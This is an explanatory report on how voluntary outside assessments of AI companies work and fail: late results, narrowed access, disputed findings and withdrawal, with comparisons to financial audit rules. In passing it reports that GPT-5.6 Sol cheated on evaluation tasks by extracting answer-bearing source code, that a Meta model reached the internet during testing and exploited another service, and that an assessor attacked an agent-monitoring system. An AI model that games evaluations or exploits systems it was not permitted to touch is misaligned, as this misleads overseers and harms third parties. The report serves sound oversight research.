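# Enforcing voluntary AI assessments: late results, narrowed access, disputed findings and withdrawal

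## What a voluntary AI assessment is and where it can break down

In a voluntary AI assessment, an outside body examines an AI company's models or safety practices with the company's permission, though no law requires the company to allow it. The outside body may call itself an evaluator or an auditor, and "assessor" covers both. The assessor looks at things the public cannot see, such as unreleased models and internal documents, and reports a conclusion to customers, investors and lawmakers, who have to rely on it without seeing the evidence. The assessment depends on the company's consent, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that the company can strongly influence when it happens, what it covers and whether the results are published.

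### Who assesses AI companies, and what they examine

Non-profit groups do much of the published work. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) studies whether the developers of the most advanced AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves, are on track to lose control of them. Donors fund METR, which accepts no money from AI companies but uses a large amount of free model access that they supply. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists fifteen evaluations up to September 2026, starting with OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude in March 2023. Twelve were partnerships with the developer. The other three were of Chinese models from DeepSeek and Qwen, which an assessor can test without an invitation because anyone can download them.

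Commercial firms do similar work for a fee. In 2026, a misconfiguration during testing by one such firm, the security company Irregular, let a Meta model reach the internet and exploit a flaw in somebody else's service, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*. The risk that testing itself will cause harm gives companies one legitimate reason to be careful about access.

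Governments have their own institutes. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. OpenAI and Anthropic already had such agreements and renegotiated them. Tom's Hardware reported that every major American developer now took part and that CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments. Britain's counterpart, the AI Security Institute, tests models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before release. This work is meant to teach government about the risks and help developers strengthen their systems, according to the institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*.

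Most assessors focus on what a model can do (such as write a working cyberattack), whether it tends to deceive, and how easily a determined user can get around its safeguards. In 2026 some also examined the company itself. A METR staff member spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents, and METR later ran a similar exercise at OpenAI. Both exercises revealed new vulnerabilities. METR also reviews the risk reports in which a company argues that its own models are safe enough. Assessors still rarely examine governance and safety culture. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues knew of no outside assessment of an AI company's safety culture.

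The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, says an assessor can check the company's own tests, test the same safety claim by its own methods, or provide expertise the company lacks. Only the first two give outsiders any assurance. A biologist who helps a company design its tests may make the model safer, but nobody should call this an audit.

### Why companies agree

OpenAI says in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it uses outside assessors because they catch blind spots and their involvement builds trust. Brundage and colleagues offer some evidence for the first reason, citing problems that the British and American institutes found and developers then fixed before release. They also expect developers to benefit commercially. A bank or ministry may buy more readily from an independently assessed company, an insurer may find the risk easier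 to price, and a record of outside testing may help in court. European law adds another incentive. Developers that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to undergo external evaluation if they can find a qualified assessor, and in return regulators presume that they comply with the AI Act. Signing is optional, and Meta had not signed when Brundage and colleagues wrote.

An assessment takes staff time, exposes secrets and can produce embarrassing headlines, all of which a competitor avoids by skipping it. The reasons for agreeing are therefore weakest when an assessor finds something bad.

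### The stages of an assessment

An assessment begins with an agreement on the model, version, risk and type of claim it will cover. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) distinguishes tests that look for the most a model can do, tests of its safeguards, and comparisons between models, and explains that each needs its own set-up. Agreeing to a comparison does not commit a company to a search for the worst case. The parties also have to agree on when to test. Testing an early version leaves time to fix problems but may miss abilities that later training adds.

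Then the company grants access. Brundage and colleagues sort access into levels. With black-box access, the assessor can only query the model and read its replies. Gray-box access adds a partial view of the model's workings, such as the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before answering. White-box access gives access to the model's internals, and "outside-the-box" access covers training data, documents and versions with the safeguards removed. Most assessors get little beyond black-box access. METR got more for its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026: the final model, a "railfree" version, the raw chain of thought and written answers to questions about the company's risk claims.

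Brundage and colleagues report that assessors rarely have more than a few weeks for testing and often have only days. Rushed testing tends to understate how dangerous a model is, because results depend on the effort put into the test. In one British test of hacking skill that OpenAI describes, raising the model's limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the units of text it may process) improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still improving when the test stopped.

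Measurement can be hard even with good access, as METR's (2026) evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time. The model often cheated, for instance by extracting source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways and trusted none of the results. Counting cheating as failure gave about 11.3 hours. Counting it as success gave more than 270 hours, beyond what the tasks can reliably measure. Excluding the cheating attempts gave 71 hours, with an uncertainty range of 13 to 11,400 hours.

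The assessor next drafts its findings, usually as an argument rather than a grade. METR concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond existing models, based partly on the long-run trend and partly on other scores that OpenAI had supplied. Government testers have also been wary of grades. techUK (2024), a British trade association, told its members that the institute did not intend its evaluations to serve as "safe" or "unsafe" labels.

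The company then reviews the draft. It may have only a comment right, which lets it read and respond to the text, or an approval right, which lets it block publication of all or part of the text. OpenAI had an approval right over METR's evaluation. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result. It also says OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion that depended on non-public information, so readers should not treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

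An assessment's findings may appear in the assessor's own report, in the company's system card (the document in which a developer describes a new model's tests and risks), or in both. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that surveys AI companies on safety, that it had the final say over what goes into its cards. Google DeepMind often mentions outside testers without naming them.

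The last stage is the release decision, which the company makes alone and the assessor cannot veto. The stages don't always happen in this order. A company can release a model while the assessor is still writing, and reviews of risk reports usually appear well after the reports themselves. For example, METR published its review of part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on 8 May.

### The public commitment and the private contract

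Two documents govern these stages. The voluntary commitment is a public promise that no law required, such as a line in a safety policy or a pledge at a summit. The assessment contract is a private agreement between the company and the assessor that covers access, secrecy, payment and publication.

Breaking a public commitment usually gives nobody a claim, meaning a right to go to court over it. Courts ordinarily enforce bargains, and a pledge to the public is seldom part of one. Customers who liked the pledge paid for software, and the company may have made the promise before choosing an assessor. When six AI companies promised outside audits in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026, they took on no new regulatory requirements, and President Trump called the accord morally binding, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence'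 Safety Accord*. However, a regulator may treat a false public statement as deception, and a large buyer can write the promise into its purchase terms. Both routes need an outside enforcer, someone beyond the voluntary arrangement who can penalise a breach.

The contract is binding, but few people can read it. OpenAI has published excerpts from its agreements with assessors, and one of those agreements makes its own terms confidential. The excerpts cover secrecy and publication. None of them guarantees the assessor a minimum testing period or a particular kind of access, though the full contracts may. The assessor is the only outsider who could sue under the contract, and it needs the company's goodwill to get access to the next model.

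A company could pledge an independent audit of its safety controls, then sign a contract covering one control, in one product, for one week. Even if the auditor fulfils the contract and the company announces the audit, a reader of the pledge cannot tell how much of it the company has kept. Sometimes the reader will not know that an assessment is under way. For unreleased models, METR (2026) shares the developer's name and the timetable only with the researchers directly involved.

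### Four failures

An assessment is late if it finishes after the date somebody needed it, whether a commitment or the model's release set that date. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reported that the accord's signatories had agreed to hire auditors by 31 December 2026 but that there was no deadline for the auditors to finish. Without one, a company can keep its promise to hire auditors and still get the results too late for them to be useful.

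Narrowed access is any cut, after the parties have agreed terms, in the models, data, staff or time available to the assessor. Financial auditors call it a scope limitation. Poor access from the start also weakens an assessment, but the assessor knew what it was accepting. Narrowing can be unintentional. Brundage and colleagues mention developers that updated a model during testing, which made the earlier results useless, and others that substituted a weaker version without telling anyone when their servers were busy.

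Findings are in dispute when the company and the assessor disagree about what the evidence supports, or about whether the assessor may state its view publicly. Anthropic argued in its February 2026 report that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* argued that the report did not adequately support that conclusion, but did not claim that the risk was high.

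Withdrawal means that a company stops participating, whether by announcing it, rewriting its promise or letting the promise lapse. A lapse is the hardest to spot because nobody announces a test that did not take place. Brundage and colleagues found that companies frequently update their systems without giving assessors a chance to re-examine them.

One failure often leads to another. An assessor that receives a model ten days late must choose between a late report and a less thorough one, and an assessor that publishes a harsh finding may wait a long time to be invited again. A result can also be inconclusive when none of this goes wrong. METR had its access to GPT-5.6 Sol, kept its conclusions through OpenAI's review and published, but it still had no number it trusted, and better contract terms would not have helped.

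### What other industries can and cannot lend

Older voluntary regimes have failed in all four ways. In a certification scheme, a company pays a testing body to check a product against a published standard and may then display the body's mark. Brundage and colleagues use the example of Underwriters Laboratories, which companies opt in to because buyers avoid products without trusted outside testing. In a trade association code, competitors write rules for themselves and the association polices its members. These regimes are comparable to AI assessment because a company submits to outside scrutiny, often pays for it, and strangers rely on the outcome. Financial auditors, who read confidential books and publish an opinion on the accounts, work under the same pressures. Arthur Andersen, the auditor of the energy company Enron, earned about $25 million from Enron for auditing and $27 million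 for consulting before Enron collapsed.

AI differs from other industries in three ways that affect which enforcement rules it can borrow. First, Brundage and colleagues put the specialised workforce at only a few hundred people worldwide, so a company that falls out with its assessor may have nobody else to hire, and an assessor that resigns in protest may leave the model unexamined. Second, companies release models quickly. METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025 and its GPT-5.1-Codex-Max fifteen weeks later, so a four-month complaints procedure would have ended after the next model was out. Third, there is no settled measure of "safe". The Frontier Model Forum concedes that AI lacks the kind of technical standards a certifier would use to test a kettle, which makes assessors' results hard to compare. It is therefore much easier to penalise a missed deadline or a cancelled login under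 a borrowed rule than an unsafe model.

Financial audit is mostly compulsory, so it offers few lessons on getting companies to take part. A listed company that drives out its auditor has to find another, while an AI company that drives out its assessor can usually carry on without one. Audit is useful for its detailed rules on disagreement. Auditors have set wording for accounts they believe to be wrong. When a client withholds records, they issue a disclaimer, a formal statement that they lacked the evidence to reach a conclusion. An AI assessor could adopt this wording unchanged, but something else would have to give the disclaimer force, since in most places a company may release a model that carries one.

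## What current AI commitments say about failure

A company and its assessor can decide in advance what follows a failed assessment. If they put that decision in the public commitment, outsiders can later tell whether the company kept to it. Such a commitment would specify whether there is a deadline, what access the assessor gets, who settles disputes, what the company must publish, and what follows if the company withdraws. Most current commitments specify one or two of these.

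### Four commitments compared

In July 2023 seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies promised to red-team their models (attack them to find weaknesses), bring in independent experts for major releases, and publish reports on what their models can and cannot do.

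Britain and South Korea announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies signed at first, and the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that others had joined by February 2025. Each company promised to publish a framework explaining what level of risk it would treat as intolerable and how it would keep its models below it.

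Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, dated 29 September 2026. The accord has four layers. The company monitors its models for dangerous abilities and for hacking. An internal team checks that the monitoring works. An external "auditor or evaluator" checks again. A committee of independent directors receives all the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems. Eastland (2026) pointed out in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that the accord lists what companies "should" do. But according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), it ends by stating that each signatory is committed to these steps whether or not the law requires them.

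Companies also write their own frameworks. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) is among the more detailed on outside review. It governs the company's Risk Reports, which also weigh the remaining risk against the benefits.

| | White House commitments, 2023 | Seoul commitments, 2024 | White House Accord, 2026 | Anthropic's policy, version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a deadline? | None for outside testing | Only for publishing a framework | For hiring an auditor, but not for finishing an audit | A section covers the timing of outside review |
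| What access does the assessor get? | No terms | No terms | No terms | A section covers reviewers' access |
| Who settles a dispute? | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody outside the company; a board committee oversees fixes | A trust can request a review and approve the reviewers |
| What must the company publish? | Its own reports on abilities, limits and safety tests | Its progress, except for sensitive details | Nothing | Risk Reports, with redactions |
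| What follows withdrawal? | No terms | No terms | No terms | A change log records revisions |

The EU's code of practice and California's SB 53 are not in the table because public authorities can enforce them.

### Deadlines for hiring, none for results

The accord had no deadlines when the executives signed it. The White House announced some on 3 December 2026, after its AI task force met the six companies. By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will put its controls in place. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. According to the White House statement in CNA (2026), each company also "will aim to" have its board committee meet by then to review compliance, which is weaker than a promise to meet.

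These dates all concern preparation, and none requires the auditors to finish, as Stan noted. Their order is also a problem, because a company can hire its auditor a month before it has any minimum standards to audit against. The board committee may then review compliance before the auditor has reported anything.

In June 2026 President Trump signed an order creating a voluntary scheme in which federal agencies examine the most advanced models for up to a month before release, according to Newsday (2026). Fortune's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) reported in August that the White House would not publish the framework for these reviews, so outsiders cannot look up what happens when a month is too short. Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposed federal framework under which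 CAISI would have to evaluate models before release, but a developer could release its model anyway if CAISI missed the deadline.

Anthropic's first policy required it to test its models every three months. In October 2024 the company disclosed that its latest tests had finished three days late, according to its change log (Anthropic, 2026). It judged that this and several other lapses posed minimal risk, and it lengthened the interval to six months so that staff would not have to rush. That reason is fair, but the company that missed the deadline also decided how much the miss mattered and set the new deadline.

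### Access, and what the auditor is auditing

None of the three joint commitments sets terms for access. Under the accord, the auditor examines only whether the company's controls "are operating as intended", and the company decides what it intended. If a company designs a monitor to check one conversation in a thousand for signs of hacking, the auditor only has to confirm that it checks one in a thousand, even if the monitor misses nearly every attack. Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, similarly objected in MercoPress' *Trump and six tech companies sign a voluntary artificial intelligence safety accord* (2026) that companies get to "define what counts as safety".

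The accord also has no rules on who may be an auditor. An article in the National Law Review lists what is missing: qualifications, independence standards, testing methods and any government role in choosing or approving the auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that two developers could therefore keep the same promise through assessments of very different rigour. One might hire a firm that had helped design the controls under review. Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI assessments and would gain from stricter entry rules, but the wording of the accord supports her argument.

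In the 2023 commitments, the first seven signatories promised outside red-teaming only for models more powerful than any then on the market. The eight companies that joined in September promised it only for models more powerful than their own best. A company could therefore release a new model below its threshold without involving outside experts and still keep its promise. At Seoul, the companies agreed only to consider outside evaluations "as appropriate".

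Anthropic's policy is the only one of the four with sections on how to choose reviewers, when they work and what they see, and what their review must contain, but those sections matter only if a review takes place. The policy plans for review by at least one "disinterested" outside party once the company's models can automate research and development. Anthropic will consider a model to have reached that point if it could replace the company's entire research staff at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI is plausibly responsible for doubling the pace of progress. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by the AI governance research group GovAI, version 3.0 made review mandatory only if Anthropic also judged that it had "significantly redacted" the report. Under that condition, review is a substitute for disclosure, so a company that publishes its whole argument does not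 need an outsider to check it, even if the argument is bad.

Since 29 April 2026, version 3.2 of Anthropic's policy has also allowed the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers. The trust is a body of outsiders who have no financial stake in the company and help choose its board, so this is better than leaving the decision to management. But it is unclear whether the trust requested a review of the August 2026 Risk Report. METR published its review of part of the February report only nine days after the trust gained this power, so the trust probably did not request that review. A sentence in each Risk Report saying whether the trust had requested a review would clear this up without revealing any secrets.

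### Disputes, publication and departure

If a company disputes an auditor's finding of a serious flaw under the accord, the dispute goes to the board committee. Its members may be independent of management, but they still owe their duties to the company. The National Law Review article adds that the accord doesn't prescribe what the committee must do about a serious finding. The committee could order a fix, commission a second opinion or accept the company's view, and people outside the company might never learn of the dispute.

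In *New voluntary commitments (AI Seoul Summit)*, the signatories promised to develop "internal accountability and governance frameworks". Anthropic's trust comes closest to a referee, but the change log lists only powers to request reviews, approve reviewers and receive regular briefings, not to decide who is right in a dispute.

These arrangements can be judged by a test that Rost (2026) borrows from the political scientist Mark Bovens in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*. Under the test, a body is accountable when others can see what it does, a competent forum can make it justify itself, and that forum can impose consequences. America's Food and Drug Administration did well, partly because it can order the recall of a medical device. A board committee under the accord might meet all three conditions for directors but none for the public. Rost compared six ways of governing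 AI and described the companies' voluntary commitments as the weakest institutional design. However, one analyst gave all the ratings, and Rost concedes that six cases cannot show whether weak design or the difficulty of overseeing advanced AI explains the pattern.

The newest joint commitment is weaker on publication than the oldest. In 2023 the companies promised public reports that included their safety evaluations and the results of adversarial testing. The companies would write these reports themselves, so an unhappy assessor gained no right to speak publicly, but readers would at least get some information. At Seoul the companies promised to be open about how they carried out their commitments, except where information would increase risk or expose commercial secrets. The accord contains no duty to publish, so the public may have to take a company's word that it passed its audit.

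Of the six companies that signed the accord, all but xAI had also made the 2023 commitments, and in principle those five still owe the public their reports. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) note in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that the Trump administration rescinded Biden's executive order on AI but nobody undid the voluntary commitments. The companies had said they would keep them until regulation covering the same issues came into force. That expiry condition is vague, since a company could argue that a state law covering some of those issues has already released it.

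No joint commitment has a procedure for leaving. A signatory does not have to give notice, explain itself or finish an assessment already under way. The British government's page notes when companies joined the Seoul commitments, but a company that stopped complying would stay on the list until somebody removed it. A company's own framework is even easier to leave because the company can rewrite it, as Anthropic did in February 2026. Anthropic keeps earlier versions online and logs the changes, so outsiders can see what it dropped.

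A company can also give its own staff ways to object. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* describes an anonymous channel for employees to report possible breaches of the scaling policy, and the company expanded its reporting channels in 2026. Employees may well be the first to notice a cancelled test. Outside assessors would need a separate channel.

### How well companies kept the 2023 commitments

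Wang and colleagues did the most thorough check of any of these promises. They divided the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken from the wording of the commitments, and scored all 16 companies on each. Two of them separately scored all 480 combinations and agreed on 75.6%, and the whole team then settled the rest. They counted only what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024, and gave a company a point only if its documents showed it had done what the indicator described.

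Companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI did best with 83% and Apple worst with 13%, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74% and the other ten companies 41%. Early signatories also did better, and Wang and colleagues suspect that they already ran their businesses more in line with the commitments. Larger companies may also simply publish more.

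The average score for "third-party reporting" was 34%, and eight companies scored zero. The score is based on two indicators: whether a company offered bounties or prizes for reporting flaws in its AI systems, and whether its existing bug bounty covered them. It doesn't measure outside assessment, because a bug bounty pays outsiders who find a fault in a product but doesn't give an assessor early access to an unreleased model or commit anyone to publishing a conclusion.

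The indicator for external red-teaming is closer to the subject, and eight of the 16 companies met it, but the bar was still low. Anthropic got its point for working with outside biosecurity experts and taking part in a public red-teaming challenge. The indicator does not cover how long the experts had, which version of the model they tested or whether Anthropic accepted their findings. The researchers took their indicators from the text of the 2023 commitments, which contained no terms on these points. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that their red-teaming covered every kind of risk the commitments named. They were also the only companies to score for sharing information with government, because they had agreements giving what was then the US AI Safety Institute access to their models.

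The scores have other limits, most of which Wang and colleagues acknowledge. A zero means the researchers found no public evidence, and only one of the eight commitments required a company to publish anything. A company that invited assessors in without disclosing it would score the same as one that never did. Companies that make no audio or image models also got full marks for labelling such content, which accounts for four of Anthropic's 24 points.

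The researchers' notes on Amazon show how much depends on judgement. They record no relevant evidence under external red-teaming, yet under a separate indicator they record that Amazon reported using external red-teaming but did not publish the results. The paper also gives two different averages for the security of model weights (the numbers a model learns in training), 17% and 22.9%. These inconsistencies don't overturn the broad finding that companies published little about how they kept their promises, but they do make a gap of a few points too small to justify ranking one company above another.

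The scores also can't show whether the commitments changed anything. Every company earned points for reporting its models' capabilities, which it would have done anyway to attract customers. To find out what a promise achieved, the researchers would have needed to know what each company was doing before it signed. They recommend that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, explaining what they did about each part of it and what was new. Anthropic's page on its voluntary commitments comes closest to this. Wang and colleagues praise it for matching each promise to an action, but it is still the company's own account of its conduct.

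### The case for leaving the terms out

Drafters keep these texts short partly to reach agreement quickly. The accord came out of a nearly two-hour White House lunch, at a time when AI agents had been breaking into other organisations' systems. Six competitors could not have negotiated access rules and a disputes procedure in an afternoon. Detailed terms also go out of date. The National Law Review article argues that a general requirement to have effective controls, and to let outsiders test them, may last longer than rules on how to build a model.

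Demanding terms may also put companies off. Six of the nearly two dozen technology executives at the lunch signed the accord. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* names Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, among those who did not. Some of the non-signers run companies that don't train the most advanced models, so the ratio overstates any reluctance. Meta is a better example because it signed the accord, which has no penalties, but as of January 2026 had not signed the EU's more detailed code.

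Politics also made a detailed accord risky. Eastland reported that Trump officials had distrusted the best-qualified assessors because many had ties to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters often favour slowing AI down. An accord that specified who could be an auditor might have got no signatures, not even the president's. Joint rules also carry a legal risk. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) warns that the signatories' plan to meet regularly and set standards may raise antitrust concerns, and that plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination on the pace of AI development. Competitors who agreed on penalties for one another would give those plaintiffs more evidence of coordination.

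The remaining argument is that evaluation methods are immature. Anthropic concedes in its policy that it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a danger threshold. METR's three incompatible time-horizon estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol suggest that the difficulty is real. If a company had promised in 2025 to stay below a certain time horizon, nobody could now say whether it had kept the promise.

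This last argument is a good reason not to write pass marks into a commitment, but it doesn't apply to most of the five questions. Even without a mature science of evaluation, a company can name the date on which its auditor will report, list the model versions the auditor will see, and promise an announcement if it ends the work early. Anyone can easily check whether the company has done these things.

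Speed is a weaker excuse for a short text than it seems, because drafters can add terms later. The White House added dates to the accord nine weeks after the signing, in a meeting with all six companies. Those dates were easy to agree, and a finishing date for the auditors would have been harder, but the meeting shows that signing a short text does not rule out expanding it later. Wang and colleagues suggest putting the detail in an appendix to keep the main text readable.

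The worry that a stricter accord would have drawn fewer signatures is harder to dismiss, since nobody knows how many companies would have signed one. In one encouraging precedent, the White House obtained voluntary commitments in 2024 on sexual images made without consent, and Meta and Microsoft each accepted obligations specific to the services they run. But that problem was narrower and no company wanted to be seen opposing action on it, whereas an outside audit of a company's most valuable product is a bigger demand.

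Even so, a short text with more signatures is not always better than a fuller one with fewer. Wang and colleagues warn that a public commitment can make a company that has changed nothing appear to have taken significant action. A bank that buys from a signatory on the false assumption that an auditor has reported would have been better off with a fuller accord that only four companies signed.

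## When the assessment runs past its deadline

Some assessments will miss the finishing date set in a commitment, and the parties need to know whether the model can be released anyway. The answer also determines which party a delay hurts, and therefore who might want one.

### Why assessments overrun

Developers often hand models over late. Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version, shortly before release, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). If the launch date doesn't move, each extra day the developer spends finishing the model leaves the assessor one day less. Apollo, which tests models for deception, received one version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and another on 26 January. Anthropic released the model on 5 February. Apollo expected the experiments it needed to take a long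 time to develop, and it gave no formal assessment.

Test runs also fail, and repeating them takes time. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that assessors with three weeks or less usually cannot re-run failed tests, adapt existing ones or design new ones.

A surprising result can create unplanned work. After METR excluded the runs in which GPT-5.6 Sol cheated, it had no data left for several of its most informative long tasks, and checking whether the wording of the instructions had encouraged the cheating would have required rerunning those tasks. After a July 2026 security incident involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, three outside researchers first got two days at OpenAI to investigate. OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in all, according to Mother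 Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They still had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

Fixing problems also takes time. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute describes a cycle of testing, fixes and more testing before a company decides whether to release a model. If a fix arrives two days before launch, nobody has time to check it. Charnock and colleagues write that a developer may change a model so much over a month that the released version differs from the one the assessors tested.

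OpenAI's September 2026 principles for assessors also include time to fix problems before the findings are published, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. This is reasonable for a security flaw, because early publication would help attackers. Without a time limit, though, the worst findings could take the longest to be published.

### How long assessors get before a release

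Nobody publishes official figures on how long assessments take. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the Substack writer miclchen, lists the testing periods that companies and assessors had disclosed up to April 2026. An AI model did the research, and miclchen checked only some of it. The list also omits assessments whose length nobody disclosed.

| Model | Release | Assessor | Time before release |
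|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | About a week |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days according to OpenAI, three weeks according to METR |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | A week or less |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
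| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute; CAISI | 8 days; one week |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute; CAISI | 3 working days; one week |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio, which tests for biological risks | 8 days |

Only the GPT-5 evaluation came close to the 20 business days that the EU's code suggests for most evaluations. METR first received the model four weeks before release and sent OpenAI its preliminary results six days before the launch. A short window may also involve little testing. CAISI's week with Claude Opus 4.5 included "at least 2–3 days" of red-teaming.

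These assessments rarely produce late reports, because the assessor stops when time runs out and leaves any remaining tests undone. A deadline rule that punishes only late reports would therefore miss most of the problem.

OpenAI offered more time in November 2026, when it agreed to let assessors work inside the company. The research lab Transluce will get six weeks from early December, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and six people from Apollo will get four months. But both groups will study OpenAI's training and internal tests, and neither assessment ends with a product launch.

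### Four rules for a late assessment

A drafter can choose among four default rules for a late assessment. The first delays the release until the assessor finishes. The second lets the release go ahead with the assessment marked incomplete. The third gives the assessment a fixed extension, with published reasons. Under the fourth, the company automatically loses some public status, such as its place on a list of assessed companies. Each rule has to work whether the company or the assessor causes the delay.

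| Rule | If the company stalls | If the assessor stalls |
|---|---|---|
| Release waits | It holds up its own product | It can hold up the product indefinitely |
| Release goes ahead, marked incomplete | It can dodge a finding and still release | It loses its influence over the release |
| Fixed extension, published reasons | It gains a few days and has to explain them | It has to sign its own explanation |
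| Automatic loss of status | It loses the status | The company may lose the status through no fault of its own |

Making the release wait gives the developer a strong reason to hand over the model early, and it is the only one of these rules that requires the findings to come before the launch. It also puts the developer at the greatest disadvantage, because rivals keep releasing models in the meantime. An assessor could exploit this by stalling, either to win a higher fee or because its staff want AI development to slow down. The proposed federal framework would protect the developer from a slow agency by making an exception when CAISI is late, but if the agency were understaffed, models could be released much as if it had approved them.

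The company can also dispute what counts as a release. OpenAI says it gave selected partners a preview of GPT-5.6 and continued testing before general availability. Staging a launch this way makes it easier to wait, since the assessor can work while a small group uses the model. But a company could call almost anything a preview. The rule also doesn't cover use inside the company, where Apollo thinks some of the most severe risks may arise long before release.

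Releasing the model with the assessment marked incomplete is closest to current practice. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and disclosed that Apollo had made no formal assessment of it. That disclosure was honest and better than saying nothing. As a general rule, though, this practice benefits a company that expects bad findings, because it can give the assessor the model late, accept the label "incomplete", which sounds clerical, and launch on time. An assessor gains little by stalling, although one afraid of upsetting a client may find "incomplete" easier to write than a harsh conclusion.

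The mark would be a stronger penalty if it had to specify which tests were missing, who caused the gap and when the assessor would fill it. Some of this is already happening. Apollo's report on its work at OpenAI will include the questions it could not assess, according to the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow their six-week pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, though they have not settled the details.

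### A fixed extension: late company accounts

American securities law has long had a version of the fixed extension. A listed company that misses the due date for its annual or quarterly report must file Form 12b-25 with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock market regulator, within one business day. It must give its reasons "in reasonable detail", according to the text of the rule on FindLaw. The company can get 15 more calendar days for an annual report, or five for a quarterly one, if it states that it could not have removed the cause of the delay without unreasonable effort or expense. If it files within the extra time, the report counts as on time.

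A company that meets the conditions gets the extension automatically, without SEC approval. Companies file about 2,849 of these notices a year, according to the SEC's *Federal Register 30-Day notice* (2025). A company that expects to need more time than the extension allows still has to file the notice but should not claim the extra days, according to SEC staff answers reproduced by PwC.

Drafters of AI assessment agreements could borrow two other details. If the company is late because an outsider, such as its auditor, could not supply a required opinion or report, it must attach a signed statement from that outsider giving the specific reasons. This makes it harder for the company and the outsider to blame each other. The company also cannot use certain forms for registering new securities until it files its own report, even during the extension. An AI company could keep its record of compliance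 for an extra 15 days but not advertise the model as independently assessed until the assessor had reported.

Some companies have filed the form but left out the embarrassing reason for the delay. In May 2020 Asta Funding notified the SEC that a quarterly report would be late. It didn't disclose that it was correcting errors in the previous year's accounts, or that it expected quarterly pre-tax income to fall by 96%, according to Cooley PubCo (2021), a law firm's blog. Asta and seven other companies settled with the SEC in 2021. Five paid $25,000 each, and three with several filing failures paid $50,000 each, Mondaq reported.

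In August 2023 the SEC (2023) announced penalties of $35,000 or $60,000 for five more companies. Each had filed a notice that did not mention corrections to its accounts, then announced those corrections 3 to 21 days later. The SEC found that the May 2022 notice from one of them, Vivic, lacked sufficient detail, according to Cooley PubCo (2023). The companies settled without admitting or denying the findings.

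These penalties are small, and the two rounds covered only 13 companies, while companies file thousands of notices a year. Only 2% to 3% of companies that filed a notice between 2015 and 2020 mentioned a possible error correction, according to Audit Analytics figures in another Mondaq article. Many of the others may have had nothing to correct, so the figure doesn't measure evasion.

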